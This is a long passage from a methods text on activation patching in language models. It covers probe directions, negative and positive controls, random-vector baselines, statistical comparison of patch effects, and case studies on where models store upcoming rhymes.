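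In *CausalGym*, by contrast, ordinary probes had a larger effect than the mean difference. The two studies differ in several ways that could explain this, including the fixed side effect and how they fitted their probes. Logistic probes usually include a penalty on large weights, and a strong penalty pulls them toward the mean difference. The per-option probes in the multiple-choice study had a very strong penalty, which may have helped their patches succeed. Results at the other extreme were similar in both studies. In *CausalGym*, the linear discriminant, which adjusts most for variation within the classes, had almost no effect, though its estimate of that variation was probably poor with only 400 examples.

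An experimenter should therefore patch along both the mean difference and the probe's weights. If only the mean-difference patch has the expected effect, the model may well use the property, and the probe's weights are a poor direction for changing it.

### Reading the results together

The table lists what the main combinations suggest if the source and target differ along the probe's direction.

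| Whole state | Probe direction | Complement | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works | Works | Fails | The output depends on the component the probe reads |
| Works | Works | Works | The state contains a second copy, or another difference that favours the same answer |
| Works | Fails | Works | The output depends on something else in the state |
| Works | Fails | Fails | Both parts have to change together, or neither moves the score far enough alone |
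| Fails | Works | Has the opposite effect | The direction patch may have activated a dormant pathway |

The last row needs the most care, because a direction patch can have a larger effect than a whole-state patch even when the direction is genuine. In GPT-2's residual stream, patching the learned direction had a larger effect than patching the whole state, and Makelov and colleagues had good evidence that the direction was genuine. The whole state may also carry something that makes the source's answer less likely.

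When replacing the whole state has the expected effect but replacing only the probe's direction doesn't, the first thing to check is the size of wᵀ(h_source − h_target). If it is close to zero, as it must have been for most of the content-aligned patches, the experiment hasn't tested the direction. If it is large, the model uses some difference between the two states, but changing the probe's component alone isn't enough to produce the effect.

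The direction the probe reads may be one of many that carry the information. In Jiang's Mamba model, patching the whole state worked, but deleting the probe's direction had little effect. Deleting up to 32 of the directions along which the states varied most also had little effect. The information may have been spread too widely for any small set of directions to matter.

When patching the whole state succeeds but patching only the probe's direction fails, the conclusion about the property depends on the pair of words. If "men" and "man" differ in little besides number, the result suggests that the model uses number in a form that the probe's direction doesn't capture. If the probe is for living things and the pair is "benches" and "man", the whole-state patch may have succeeded only because the words also differ in number.

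## Negative controls at other positions and with other sources

A patch from "men" to "man" overwrites a whole state mid-computation. The overwriting itself might make the model switch from "is" to "are", whatever the source's state contained. Dahiya and Blondin (2026) found an effect of this kind in *Copying Before Suppression*, while studying how Pythia-160M learns the two-name task that Zhang and Nanda also used. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the right next word is "Mary", the name that occurs once. Early in training, the model prefers the repeated name.

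At that stage, they replaced the states at the second "John" in layers 3 to 5 with states from a sentence that had a different name there, such as "Alice". This raised the logit difference between the right name and the repeated one by 0.953. Replacing the same states with random vectors of equal norm (length) raised it by 0.920. In the fully trained model, the two replacements lowered it by 4.123 and 4.126. The similar results with random vectors show that the effect came from disrupting the state. Without this control, the first result would have looked like a transfer of information from the other sentence.

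### The rival explanations

A negative control is a patch that should not have the predicted effect if the hypothesis is right. The table lists the main ones for a patch from "men" to "man".

| Control | What the experimenter writes | Rival explanation it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Self-patch | The target's own state at "man" | The code is faulty |
| Unrelated span | States from the source run at equally many subwords elsewhere in the sentence | Overwriting any part of the sentence would do |
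| Unrelated source | The state at a noun from another sentence, such as "car" | Any foreign state at this site would do |
| Zero or random vector | Zeros, or random numbers with the norm of a real state | Disrupting the state is enough |
| Unrelated source with the same answer | A state from another input that has the same answer | The patch carries the answer and not the concept |

Zhang and Xin (2026), in *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting*, follow the rule that each control should isolate exactly one rival explanation. They translated the states of Pythia-160M with a learned linear map and wrote them into the larger Pythia-410M while it answered multi-step questions. The larger model answered 8.84% of 396 questions correctly without patching, and 0.25% with the translated states in place of its own. A self-patch again gave exactly 8.84%,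 so the code that writes the states did not cause the drop.

A self-patch also passes if the code writes nothing, or if it reads and writes at the wrong word in both runs. It therefore needs to be paired with a second patch that is known to change the output. Zhang and Xin had two such patches. Patching in zeros reduced the model's accuracy to 0.25%, and patching in random vectors reduced it to 0%.

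Another of Zhang and Xin's controls is less convincing. Translated states from the wrong question gave about 0.5%, and those from the right question did no better (0.25%, or 0.76% after rescaling them to a normal norm). Zhang and Xin take the wrong-question result as a sign that the match between state and question matters, but we can't infer that from this control when the main patch has no benefit either.

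### A control position where nothing could happen

The value of an unrelated-span control depends heavily on which span the experimenter picks. *Where does an LLM begin computing an instruction?* used such a control on three Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. One of its prompts lists two facts, "glyph: sigma" and "fruit: orange", then gives a rule, the line "field: glyph", and a request for a one-word answer. The source prompt has "field: fruit" instead, which changes the right answer from "sigma" to "orange". The researchers patched the states at this keyword one layer at a time. Patching often flipped the answer in the early layers, but almost never did after a certain layer. They call this layer the onset and interpret it as the point where the model stops reading the instruction and starts to carry it out.

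The control was to patch the same number of subwords from the facts, which are identical in both prompts. It was meant to rule out flips caused by a subword's position, general patterns of attention or the scale of the activations. The flip rate was zero at every layer.

The control can't have done this if the other prompts resemble the printed ones. In all six pairs the paper prints, the facts come before the keyword, and only the keyword differs. The states at the facts are therefore identical in both runs, so patching replaces each state with itself and can only have zero effect.

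The result is still somewhat useful for checking the indexing, since a patch that landed on the keyword by mistake would have produced flips. It also implies that the unpatched models never gave the source's answer to the target prompt. But it provides no evidence about routing artefacts, because the control did not disturb the routing.

Dahiya and Blondin faced the same obstacle. The other positions they wanted to test all came before the second "John", so a matched source would have had identical states there, and they used random vectors instead. One position was the word right after the first mention of the repeated name, which should have no special role. Random vectors there lowered the logit difference by 0.815 early in training and by 4.450 in the trained model, which is more than at the second "John". Random vectors do damage almost anywhere, so they can't show that a position is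 unimportant. Dahiya and Blondin conclude more narrowly that the effect changes direction during training only at the second "John".

### What an informative control position needs

For a small change, the effect of a patch at position c is approximately

effect ≈ g · (s_c − t_c)

where s_c and t_c are the states at that position in the source and target runs, and g is the gradient, which measures how strongly the output score responds to each number in the state. The experimenter wants to learn about g. If s_c and t_c are equal, the effect is zero for any g. A control position is therefore informative only if it meets three conditions:

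1. It comes at or after the first difference between the two inputs.
2. The two runs' states differ there by about as much as at the tested site.
3. The hypothesis predicts that this difference does not affect the output.

If a control position comes after the first difference between the inputs but has the same subword in both, its states differ only once attention brings in information from the changed word. An experimenter should therefore measure the size of s_c − t_c at each layer and report it next to the control's flip rate.

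This incoming information is hard to deal with because it may be exactly what the model uses. In the instruction study, the line "Final answer only: one word." comes after the keyword, so its states can differ between the runs. In the earliest layers, patching this line should do nothing if the model still has to read the keyword at its own position. Around the onset, the same patch might well flip the answer. In the study, patches at the last subword of the prompt started to work only some layers after keyword patches had stopped working. In the layers between, other positions probably hold part of the information, and the format line is an obvious candidate. The drop in the effect of keyword patches would then show when the model has moved the information elsewhere, which need not be when it starts to carry out the instruction.

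One way around the difficulty is to vary a word that has no bearing on the verb. For example, the target can be "The man near the red car" and the source "The man near the blue car", with the patch at the colour word. The two states come from different words, so they differ at every layer, but the sentences have the same subject, so the patch can't carry a difference in number. If the verb still changes, overwriting a word's state is enough to change it, and the effect of the patch at "man" needs another explanation. Adding the colour word doesn't interfere with the main experiment, because it comes after the noun and can't affect the noun's state.

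### Choosing an unrelated source

The experimenter can keep the tested position and change the source of the patch. Zeros and random vectors are the easiest sources to produce, but a patch can outperform them simply because it is a real state. Real states share a large component, as the analysis of averaged states showed, and the later layers may fail on a random vector only because it lacks that component. A real state from an unrelated input is a stricter control because it has the shared component.

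But random vectors sometimes work surprisingly well. Tai (2026), in *Auditing CoT Answer-Hijack Patches*, added misleading text to arithmetic problems that two models could otherwise solve, and kept the problems where the text led to a wrong answer. As the model began its response, Tai copied one state from the run without the misleading text into the run with it. The table gives the share of 100 problems that the patched model solved. The last column uses a state from the same source run but a different layer.

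| Model and set-up | Matched source (%) | Random vector (%) | Zeros (%) | Other layer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, first set-up | 45 | 42.3 | 31 | 50 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, first set-up | 40 | 42 | 20 | 25 |
| Llama-3-8B, second set-up | 70 | 52 | 52 | 12 |

In the first two rows, the matched state did no better than random vectors. Tai shows that matched patches alone cannot establish whether the matched state does better, because a 45% success rate is compatible both with random vectors that always fail and with random vectors that succeed just as often.

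The control rates were probably high because the models could already solve these problems, so anything that weakened the influence of the misleading text could return them to the right answer. A patch from "men" to "man" is less vulnerable to this problem, because disruption alone is not particularly likely to make a model favor "are" in a singular sentence. Care matters most when the source's answer is also the one the model would give by default.

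Unrelated real sources have given cleaner results in other studies. States from an unrelated word closed only 1 to 2% of the gap in Busigin and Pinter's test of next-word predictions. *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* replaced the matched source with other items in 50 random arrangements per model. Average recovery was negative, so these items' states pushed the answer away from the source's. In all five models, the matched source produced higher recovery than the best of the 50 controls.

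*Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* (2026) describes controls for patching between two runs on the same prompt, one with a correct answer and one with a false answer. Using a correct run on a different prompt as the source tests whether a state from any correct run would have the same effect. Using another false run on the same prompt as the source tests whether the answer changes whenever the state comes from a different run.

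Which source counts as a negative control depends on the hypothesis. If the state at "men" transfers grammatical number, a state at "dogs" from an unrelated sentence should also change "is" to "are". Success with "dogs" would therefore be further evidence for the hypothesis, and the negative control would be another singular noun, such as "car". Darade and Thorat ran negative controls of this type with sources that had the same digit position as the target but a different number or base.

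It is easy to choose a negative control that should succeed if the hypothesis is true. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* studies prompts with several examples of a rule. One of its controls is a source with the same rule and the same number of examples but different tokens, and the researchers require the matched source to do better than this control. If the patched attention heads carry the rule in an abstract form, the control should work too. Its failure would suggest that the heads carry something tied to the particular tokens.

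### Carrying the concept or only the answer

In multiple-choice tasks, a patched state can produce the right answer even if it carries only the answer's letter, such as "B". Ravisankar, Han and colleagues (2025) controlled for this in *Can you map it to English?* They took 148 reading-comprehension questions that Llama-3.1-8B answered correctly in English but not in Italian, and copied states from the English prompt into the Italian one. For the control, they copied states from an unrelated English question whose right answer had the same letter.

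At layer 14, patching the second-to-last subword of the prompt corrected 102 of the 148 Italian answers (68.9%). For 61 of them (41.2% of the 148), only the matched English question worked. The unrelated question also corrected the other 41, so about two in five successes may have needed only the answer letter. The matched source had a clear advantage in only a few middle layers. Without the control, the high flip rates in later layers would have looked like the strongest evidence that the model was using the English meaning.

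The 61 remaining cases show that the state carried something specific to the question. This could be the meaning of the passage, as Ravisankar and colleagues suggest, or only the content of the correct option.

An experimenter can test whether a patch carries grammatical number or the source's finished answer by choosing a target that takes different answer words. Suppose the model continues the source "The men in the park" with "are" and the target "Yesterday the man in the park" with "was". A patch at "park" should then produce "were" if it carries number and "are" if it carries the finished answer.

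### Replacing the state by degrees

*When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* uses a graded version of the random-vector control. The main experiment gave Llama-3.1-8B school maths problems and copied single states from a written-out solution into a prompt that asked for the answer alone. For the control, the researchers turned each copied state h partly toward a random direction:

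h̃ = |h| (α ĥ + √(1 − α²) û)

Here ĥ is the unit vector in the direction of h, and û is a random unit vector orthogonal to it, so h̃ has the same norm as h for every α. At α = 1 the patch is the original one, and at α = 0 it keeps only the norm of h.

| α | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers (%) | 100.0 | 82.5 | 67.0 | 33.3 | 20.7 |

The researchers conclude that about a fifth of the effect is generic disturbance and that the rest depends on the content of the state. However, they ran the control only on patches that had already worked, about 65,000 of them in 100 problems, so the 100% at the left of the table is a result of selection. Across all patches, real states succeeded only about 20 to 31% of the time, depending on layer depth. Even if some of the successes were luck, the table would look much the same, because a slightly altered state usually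 leads to the same output, while a very different one effectively resamples the output.

The random-vector control excluded the failed patches because noise might turn some of them into successes by chance. The control is meant to measure those chance successes, so a fair comparison would replace every state with a random vector, whether or not the original patch had worked, and compare the two overall success rates.

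The study's main finding, that at least one patch produced the right answer for 99.5% of problems, has no control with an equal number of attempts. The figures above imply roughly 2,400 patches per problem. If a random vector succeeded once in 500 attempts, and the attempts were independent, at least one of 2,400 would succeed for 99% of problems. Attempts on the same problem are not independent, so the real figure for random vectors would be lower, but finding out how much lower would take an experiment.

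### Four controls in one experiment

Abo Mokh, Lynn and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Arabic Dialects for Math Problems*, used four controls together. They tested three Gemma 4 models on school maths problems in Standard Arabic and five dialects. Each problem had one version that kept the names, places and currencies of the English original and another that replaced them with local ones. When a model solved only one version, the researchers patched the states at the changed words from one version into the other. The controls were no patch, a self-patch, a patch using states from the changed words of a different problem, and a patch at an unrelated span of the same length.

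These results are for the best layer. The last column shows how much closer the patch brought the model's states to those of the source run, where 0 means no closer and 1 means identical.

| Patch | Right answers (%) | Movement toward the source |
|---|---|---|
| Changed words, same problem | 54.7 | 0.31 |
| Changed words, different problem | 52.3 | 0.31 |
| Unrelated span | 35.7 | 0.22 |

The 19-point lead over the unrelated span suggests that position matters. The lead over a different problem is only 2.4 points, and Abo Mokh and colleagues give no confidence intervals. They conclude that the changed words play a causal role, but leave open whether the model uses the particular name or something more general about the version.

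The small difference may be partly due to how they handled split words. When two names had different numbers of subwords, they copied only as many states as the shorter name had, starting from the first. If the source's name was longer, the state at its last subword, which is the most likely to represent the whole name, was not copied. The matched patch may then have carried little more information about the name than a patch from another problem did.

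The rates are also hard to interpret on their own. Abo Mokh and colleagues patched each pair in both directions. Each pair has one solved version, so if they pooled the two directions, the unpatched model would already be right in half of the runs. They show the results for the unpatched model and the self-patch only in a graph. Both versions of a problem also have essentially the same solution, so a model disturbed by the patch can reach the right answer without any information from the source.

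### Positive controls

A patch may have no effect because the model does not use the patched state, because the patch went to the wrong position, or because the score is too coarse to register a change. A positive control is a patch that should have an effect, run with the same code, pairs and score as the test. If it does have an effect, a wrong position or a coarse score is unlikely to explain the null result.

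The simplest controls are patches with predictable results. For example, Ravisankar and colleagues found that copying the last subword's state in the last layer corrected nearly 100% of the Italian answers, as it had to, because the model predicts the next subword from that state. The early keyword patches in the instruction study are also controls of this kind.

In that study, flip rates at the last subword of the prompt never reached those at the keyword, which suggests an error in the patching. The researchers take the gap to mean that the last subword has a weaker influence, but copying that subword's state after the last layer must give the source's answer as reliably as changing the keyword does. The patch may have been one position or one layer too early.

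Patches that are certain to succeed test the code and the score, but not whether the experiment could detect a modest effect at the site being studied. A better positive control for this is to patch a different variable at the same site. For example, if patching a probe's direction for living things at "man" doesn't change the verb, the experimenter can check whether patching grammatical number at the same position and layer does. Copying only a fraction of the difference between the two states, such as a tenth and then a fifth, shows how small a transfer the score can detect.

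Zhang and Xin's negative result lacks a control showing that a helpful state would have raised the score. Their self-patch showed only that the code does no harm. They could have added one by copying in Pythia-410M's own states from a prompt that contained the answer.

### Comparing the effect with the control

It is tempting to report that the matched patch had a significant effect and the control did not. This doesn't show that the two differ, because one may fall just above the threshold and the other just below it. The quantity to estimate is the average difference,

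D = (1/n) Σᵢ (eᵢ − cᵢ)

where eᵢ is the effect of the matched patch on pair i, cᵢ is the effect of the control on the same target, and n is the number of pairs. A bootstrap gives a confidence interval: draw n pairs at random with replacement, recompute D, repeat this thousands of times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. If the effects are recoveries, both must use the gap between the matched source and the target as the denominator.

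With flip rates, D depends only on the pairs where the two patches disagree:

D = (n₁ − n₂)/n

Of n pairs, n₁ flip only under the matched patch and n₂ only under the control, so the difference in flip rates is (n₁ − n₂)/n. For the Italian questions, n₁ was 61 and n was 148, so the difference is 41.2 percentage points if n₂ was 0 and smaller otherwise.

The pair is the unit of analysis, however many patches the experimenter runs on it. The 65,000 patches in the chain-of-thought study come from 100 problems and carry far less information than 65,000 separate problems would. Pairs can also be related to each other. If an experiment puts 20 nouns into 50 sentences each, a few unusual nouns may drive the result, so a bootstrap should draw nouns first and then sentences. Dahiya and Blondin applied this principle to their sentence templates when testing individual attention heads, but they point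 out that most of their models had only three groups of templates, so even these intervals are based on little independent data.

The matched patch and the control also need the same search over layers. Suppose no layer has any effect, and chance moves each layer's estimate by about 5 percentage points. The best of 32 independent layers would then be about 10 points too high on average. If the experimenter picks the layer where the matched patch did best and runs the control only there, only the matched patch's rate is inflated. Searching for the best layer separately for each, as Abo Mokh and colleagues seem to have done, makes the comparison fairer but inflates both rates.

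It is better to choose the layer on one set of pairs and run both patches on another. Tai chose layers on 30 problems and compared the sources on 100 others. Randomly splitting the 30 problems in half showed that the choice of a single layer can be unreliable. In the three set-ups with clear evidence that the layer mattered, the two halves had the same best layer in 33%, 49% and 0% of the splits. Ranges of neighbouring layers were more stable.

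You, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering*, combined several of these precautions. Their models could answer a question themselves or give up points to consult an expert. The researchers patched between prompts that stated different point losses or worded the loss differently. They chose the patching sites using 128 questions, tested them on 512 others in both directions, and adjusted the effects for those of a random perturbation with the same norm. They assessed significance with a sign-flip test, which compares the observed average effect with averages obtained by randomly reversing the sign of each question's effect, and corrected for making 36 comparisons. In 18 of these, the patch shifted the model's preference as predicted in both directions.

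When there are many control sources, a simple test is to see where the matched source ranks among them. In *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets*, the matched source ranked first among 51 arrangements in each model. If it were no better than the others, the chance of it ranking first would be 1/51, or about 2%, per model.

Showing that a control works as well as the matched source takes more data. In Tai's first set-up with Llama-3-8B, the matched source led random vectors by 2.7 points, with a 95% interval from −6.7 to +12.0. Tai had decided in advance to treat leads of up to 25 points as small, and the result meets this standard, but a real advantage of 10 points remains possible. Tai also derives how many pairs are enough to estimate the difference to within Δ, with a probability of error of at most α:

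n = (2/Δ²) · ln(2/α)

For a margin of 10 percentage points and an error rate of 5%, the formula gives 738 pairs. It covers the worst case, so fewer pairs are enough when the matched patch and the control tend to succeed on the same targets.

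## What a successful transfer and a failed one show

When a language model writes a rhyming couplet, the last word of the first line restricts how the second line can end. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, used couplets to test whether models prepare the rhyme in advance. Given "She felt a sudden sense of fright," and a line break, a model might continue "and hoped that dawn would end the night." On average, the rhyme word comes about eight subwords after the break. They asked whether a probe can already read the rhyme word at the break, and whether the model uses what the probe reads. They tested 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters.

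### Reading the rhyme at the line break

Ma and Rui had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 1,200 couplets. They removed the second lines, let each model write its own, and trained linear probes to predict the model's rhyme word from a single state. In the largest model of each family, probes at the last word of the first line and at the line break did far better than probes at the words after the break. On ordinary text, a probe predicting the subword eight places ahead did no better than a guess based on word frequency.

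The break's advantage over the first subword of the second line grew with model size. In Gemma-3 it rose from 0.11 at 1 billion parameters to 0.38 at 27 billion. In Qwen3 and Llama-3 it was clearly above zero only in larger models.

A probe could succeed here even if the model hasn't planned anything. If attention has copied "fright" to the break, the probe may have learned only that "night" often follows "fright". Ma and Rui also point out that the information may collect at the break without any later layer using it.

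### Redirecting the rhyme

They then patched between five pairs of prompts. The prompts in a pair differed only in the last word of the first line, such as "fright" and "fear", and both included the first three words of the second line. For each pair, layer and position, Ma and Rui sampled 20 completions and counted those that rhymed with the source prompt's word. A patch from "fear" to "fright" succeeded if the line ended in a word such as "appear".

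In Gemma-3-27B, patches at the last word worked well in the early layers and then lost most of their effect around layer 30, where patches at the break began to work. Patches at the break worked best at layer 33, where 63% of completions used the source's rhyme (95% interval 48 to 78%). In the other 13 models, patches at the break had little or no effect at any layer, and no interval extended above 21%. In all of those models that could rhyme reliably, the last word continued to determine the rhyme.

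In another test, Ma and Rui replaced the states at one position in every layer at once. The table gives the share of completions that took the source's rhyme in six of the models.

| Model | Last word patched (%) | Line break patched (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 85 | 67 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75 | 2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 76 | 1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15 | 2 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 1 | 7 |

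Replacing the last word's states in every layer is nearly the same as typing the source's word, so the middle column mostly measures how often each model rhymes at all and provides a useful ceiling. In Gemma-3-27B, patching at the break succeeds 67% of the time, against a ceiling of 85%. Qwen3-0.6B hardly ever rhymes, so no patch could have redirected it, and we can't infer from its result at the break where it stores the rhyme.

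The right-hand column shows the effect of replacing every layer at the break, so that later words can read only the source's states there. This moved just 2% of completions in Llama-3.1-70B, which rules out the possibility that the layer-by-layer patches failed because they missed the right layer.

### Baselines and sample size

Ma and Rui ran two baselines, replacing the copied state with either zeros or a state from an unrelated sentence about sunny weather. Both almost never produced the source's rhyme, with upper limits of at most 17% at any layer. The real patch reached 96% in Gemma-3-27B and 90% in Qwen3-32B on the "fright" and "fear" pair.

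However, they ran these baselines at the last word, where the effect is not in doubt, and not at the break. The evidence against an artefact at the break is indirect. Gemma's tokenizer makes the comma and the newline separate subwords, and patching the comma had almost no effect. The comma comes after the changed word, so its states can differ between the runs, and patching it could have changed the rhyme. Overwriting the break also had no effect in the other models, and general damage would be unlikely to favour words that rhyme with "fear". A direct control would copy the state at the break from a couplet with a third rhyme, and the model should then produce that rhyme.

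The sample has only five pairs, whose success rates at layer 33 ranged from 40 to 90%. Ma and Rui computed their interval by resampling pairs. Five pairs allow only 126 different resamples, and intervals from so few tend to be too narrow. A t-interval with the same spread would run from about 39 to 87%. The peak success rate is also biased upward because it is the highest of many layers.

A steering experiment checked the result, using average differences between rhyme families from 100 prompts per family. Steering at the break in Gemma-3-27B produced the new rhyme in 85 to 95% of completions across layers 30 to 40. It had no clear effect at the break in Qwen3-32B or Llama-3.1-70B. The size of the patching effect is therefore uncertain, but the evidence looks strong that it exists in Gemma-3-27B and is absent in the other two models.

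### Five attention heads

To find out how the rhyme reaches the break in Gemma-3-27B, Ma and Rui ranked the attention heads in layers 27 to 45 by how strongly they attend from the break to the last word. The top three put 95 to 99% of their attention on that word. Replacing any single head's output at the break with its output from the source run had no measurable effect, and replacing the top three together had almost none. Replacing the top five produced the source's rhyme in 46% of completions, about three quarters of the effect of replacing the whole state. Replacing randomly chosen heads never produced that rhyme. An experimenter who tested only the top three heads would therefore have wrongly concluded that they didn't matter.

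In a stricter version, called path patching, Ma and Rui first ran the target prompt with only the state at the last word replaced, and stored the five heads' outputs at the break. They then inserted these outputs into an otherwise unchanged target run. The success rate was 57%, or 90% of the whole-state result. The paper's abstract gives the 90% figure as the heads' share of the model's capacity to route the rhyme.

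That figure may not be better evidence than the 46%. If the replacement in the first step starts in an early layer, the first run is nearly identical to the source run, because the prompts differ only where the replacement is made. The two methods should then give the same result, and the gap between them would be sampling noise. Either way, the five heads account for much of the effect.

### The dispute over planning sites

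The line break became a candidate because *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reported planning there in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a closed model from Anthropic. The researchers used a cross-layer transcoder, a separate network that approximates a model's MLPs with a large set of learned features. After "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Haiku wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" were already active at the line break. When the researchers suppressed these features, Haiku could write "His hunger was a powerful habit" instead, so the features influenced both the rhyme and the words leading up to it.

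In *What's the plan?* (2026), Maar, Paperno and colleagues looked for the same thing in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Steering at the last word of the first line changed the rhyme in every model. Steering at the break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. This agrees with Ma and Rui, who did not test Gemma 2. Maar and colleagues also note that Lindsey and colleagues did not analyse the last word, so Haiku may use both positions too.

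In Gemma 2 9B, two attention heads attend to the first line's last word and the line break after it throughout the second line. Maar and colleagues copied these heads' outputs from a steered run into an unsteered one for four couplets, which recovered 59 to 93% of the effect of steering. Much of the rhyme information therefore passes through heads that can attend to either position.

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, traced a different route in Qwen3 models of up to 14 billion parameters. These models begin the second line with little preparation. Near the end of that line, certain features become active and direct attention back to the end of the first line, and attention then brings over features for the sound of the rhyme.

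When Hanna and Ameisen replaced those sound features at the end of the first line, the 8- and 14-billion-parameter models switched to the new rhyme in about 40% of couplets. The models' ordinary success rate at rhyming was also modest, about 60% in the largest. These results are consistent with Ma and Rui's null result at the line break in Qwen only if the features that matter are at the last word. In Qwen, the comma and newline form a single subword directly after that word, so the two sites are easy to confuse.

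The studies also disagree about what counts as a plan. Maar and colleagues deleted the first line and the final rhyme word, then had the model fill in that word again. All the models chose the right rhyme family more often than chance, which suggests that the second line had been leading up to the rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen tested whether a line written under steering makes the new rhyme easier to reach than the original line does. They found no clear difference and conclude that the models prepare the rhyme but do little to build the line around it. Ma and Rui's patches cannot settle this, because a state that only relays the sound of "fear" to later words would redirect the rhyme just as well as one that already contains "appear".

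In *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, Jacopin (2026) first used Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B to replicate work by Lindsey and colleagues. "Prolepsis" is his term for an early decision that no later layer corrects. He suppressed the features for one rhyme, injected a feature for a word such as "around", and tried every position in the prompt. The probability of "around" rose from about 0.00000005 to 0.457 when he intervened at the last position and stayed flat when he intervened anywhere else.

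This result has little to do with planning. The last position predicts the next word, and Jacopin selected features that point toward particular words, so injecting one there should raise that word's probability. The feature for "around" is also in layer 22 of a model whose last layer is 25, so an injection at an earlier position has almost no layers left through which to affect the output. In a correction from July 2026, Jacopin renamed the position a "commitment site" and reported that interventions at the line break have no effect in these two models.

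### What a failed patch leaves open

In Llama-3.1-70B, a probe can decode the coming rhyme at the line break, yet patching the line break changes nothing. The simplest explanation is that the model doesn't use that information, but there are others. Tokens in the second line may attend directly to the original word, other positions may hold copies of the information, later layers may undo the change, or the patch may have covered too few positions to outweigh the unpatched ones.

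Hanna and Ameisen's circuit is a case of rereading. If the model attends back to "stayed" when choosing the second line's rhyme, patching the state at the break has no effect. The null result is then correct, because the model doesn't depend on that state, but it doesn't show whether the model could use the state if the original word were unavailable.

Maar and colleagues tested this in Gemma 3 27B by blocking attention. The model still rhymed well when they blocked attention to either the last word or the line break, and failed only when they blocked both. Either position is therefore enough on its own, so neither is necessary. Blocking attention to the last word must still have let the line break attend to it, since information about the rhyme could hardly have reached the break otherwise.

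When Ma and Rui patched the same model, replacing the last word's state had little effect after layer 30. That result alone might suggest that the model no longer uses the word and depends on the break instead. The blocking experiment shows that the word can still supply the rhyme, though perhaps only through lower layers. Running the blocking experiment on Llama-3.1-70B would show whether the break can also supply the rhyme in that model.

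### One position and twelve

*Gathered, Not Admitted* gives the clearest example of a patch that covered too little. Patching one position barely changed the model's choices, but patching twelve did change them. Each prompt has a table that assigns letters to four languages, followed by a passage in one of them, and the model must give the letter for the passage's language. A successful patch makes the model look up the source passage's language in the target prompt's table.

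In Qwen3.6-27B, patching the last four subwords of the question raised the rate of the predicted letter by 12.5 percentage points over the other wrong letters. Patching the last six raised it by 29 points, not far below the result for twelve.

Patching more positions lowered the share of right answers, from 90% with one position to 55% with twelve. Some of that fall is the intended effect, but according to the paper, the twelve-position patch is partly destructive and the four-position patch is the cleanest.

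It is less certain why patching one position is not enough. The other words of the question may hold copies of the target's language, or the model may read the language again from the passage. Results from patching at different layers give some evidence. When the study patched the last position at layer 33, the source's language was gone at layers 46 to 51. After a patch at layer 36, about half of the effect remained, and after a patch at layer 39 or later, all of it did.

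*Gathered, Not Admitted* favours rereading as the explanation, because layers above an early patch can still attend to the unchanged passage. To test this, the study also patched the last twelve subwords of the passage, which made no difference. But the rest of the passage was still in the target's language, so the model could have identified the language from there. The early change may also have faded because later layers overwrote it, or because the copied state fitted poorly with the states around it. Blocking attention to the whole passage after the patch would help separate these explanations.

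Later layers can also undo a change without rereading anything. Jacopin added the difference between states for "France" and "Germany" to a state, and found that small changes shrank by 81% in Llama and 92% in Gemma within one or two layers. Changes lasted only if they were larger than about 1.2 times the normal distance between the two states. This is a serious problem for patches along a probe's direction, because they leave the rest of the target's state in place for later layers to use. It matters less for a whole-state patch, which leaves nothing of the target at the patched position, so the old value can only come back from other positions.

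### Positions that only work together

A patch at one position can also fail because it makes the prompt inconsistent. In the patching experiment of *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets*, a typical prompt contains a rule that in this game "small" means "big", followed by a question about a synonym of "small". The right answer is "big", but the usual meaning of "small" favours "tiny". In the source prompt, a neutral word such as "item" replaces "small" in both places. The score is the logit of "big" minus the logit of "tiny".

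The table shows recovery in two of the five models, at the layer where patching all three positions worked best.

| Positions patched | Gemma-2-2B, layer 12 | Qwen2.5-1.5B, layer 3 |
|---|---|---|
| "small" in the definition | 0.07 | −2.46 |
| "big" in the definition | 0.22 | 0.03 |
| "small" in the question | 0.30 | −2.35 |
| "small" and "big" in the definition | 0.32 | −2.31 |
| "big" in the definition and "small" in the question | 0.59 | −2.20 |
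| "small" in both places | 0.69 | 0.89 |
| All three | 1.05 | 0.99 |

The large negative values in Qwen make sense because replacing only the first "small" leaves a prompt that defines "item" but asks about "small", which no longer has a special meaning. The model should then prefer "tiny" even more than before. With single patches, the model seems not to benefit from the neutral word at either place, but patching both places recovers 0.89.

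Patching both places at an early layer is nearly the same as typing the neutral word, so the 0.89 isn't surprising. The third position is more interesting because both prompts have the same word there. Adding it improved recovery in all five models, even at layer 3, so the state at "big" must already contain some information about the word it defines. Gemma-2-2B gives stronger evidence of interaction because its patch is at a middle layer, where the three single recoveries add up to only 0.59 and the joint patch reaches 1.05.

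The comparison favours the three-position patch somewhat, because the researcher chose the layer where it did best. On items not used to choose the layer or positions, this patch still beat the best pair by 0.11 to 0.39 on average, though the intervals for the two instruction-tuned models included zero.

Testing every combination of positions quickly becomes impractical, because the number of combinations grows from seven for three positions to 4,095 for twelve. Experimenters can instead start by patching the whole span, then remove positions one at a time. If patching the whole span has no effect in any layer, but a positive control does, copies within the span can't explain the failure, though the original word may still be represented outside it.

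### States the model would not produce

A successful patch raises the opposite worry, that the model responds to the inserted state in a way it never would in ordinary use. Ma and Rui acknowledge that, in their own result, the state at the break may affect the rhyme only because they put it there.

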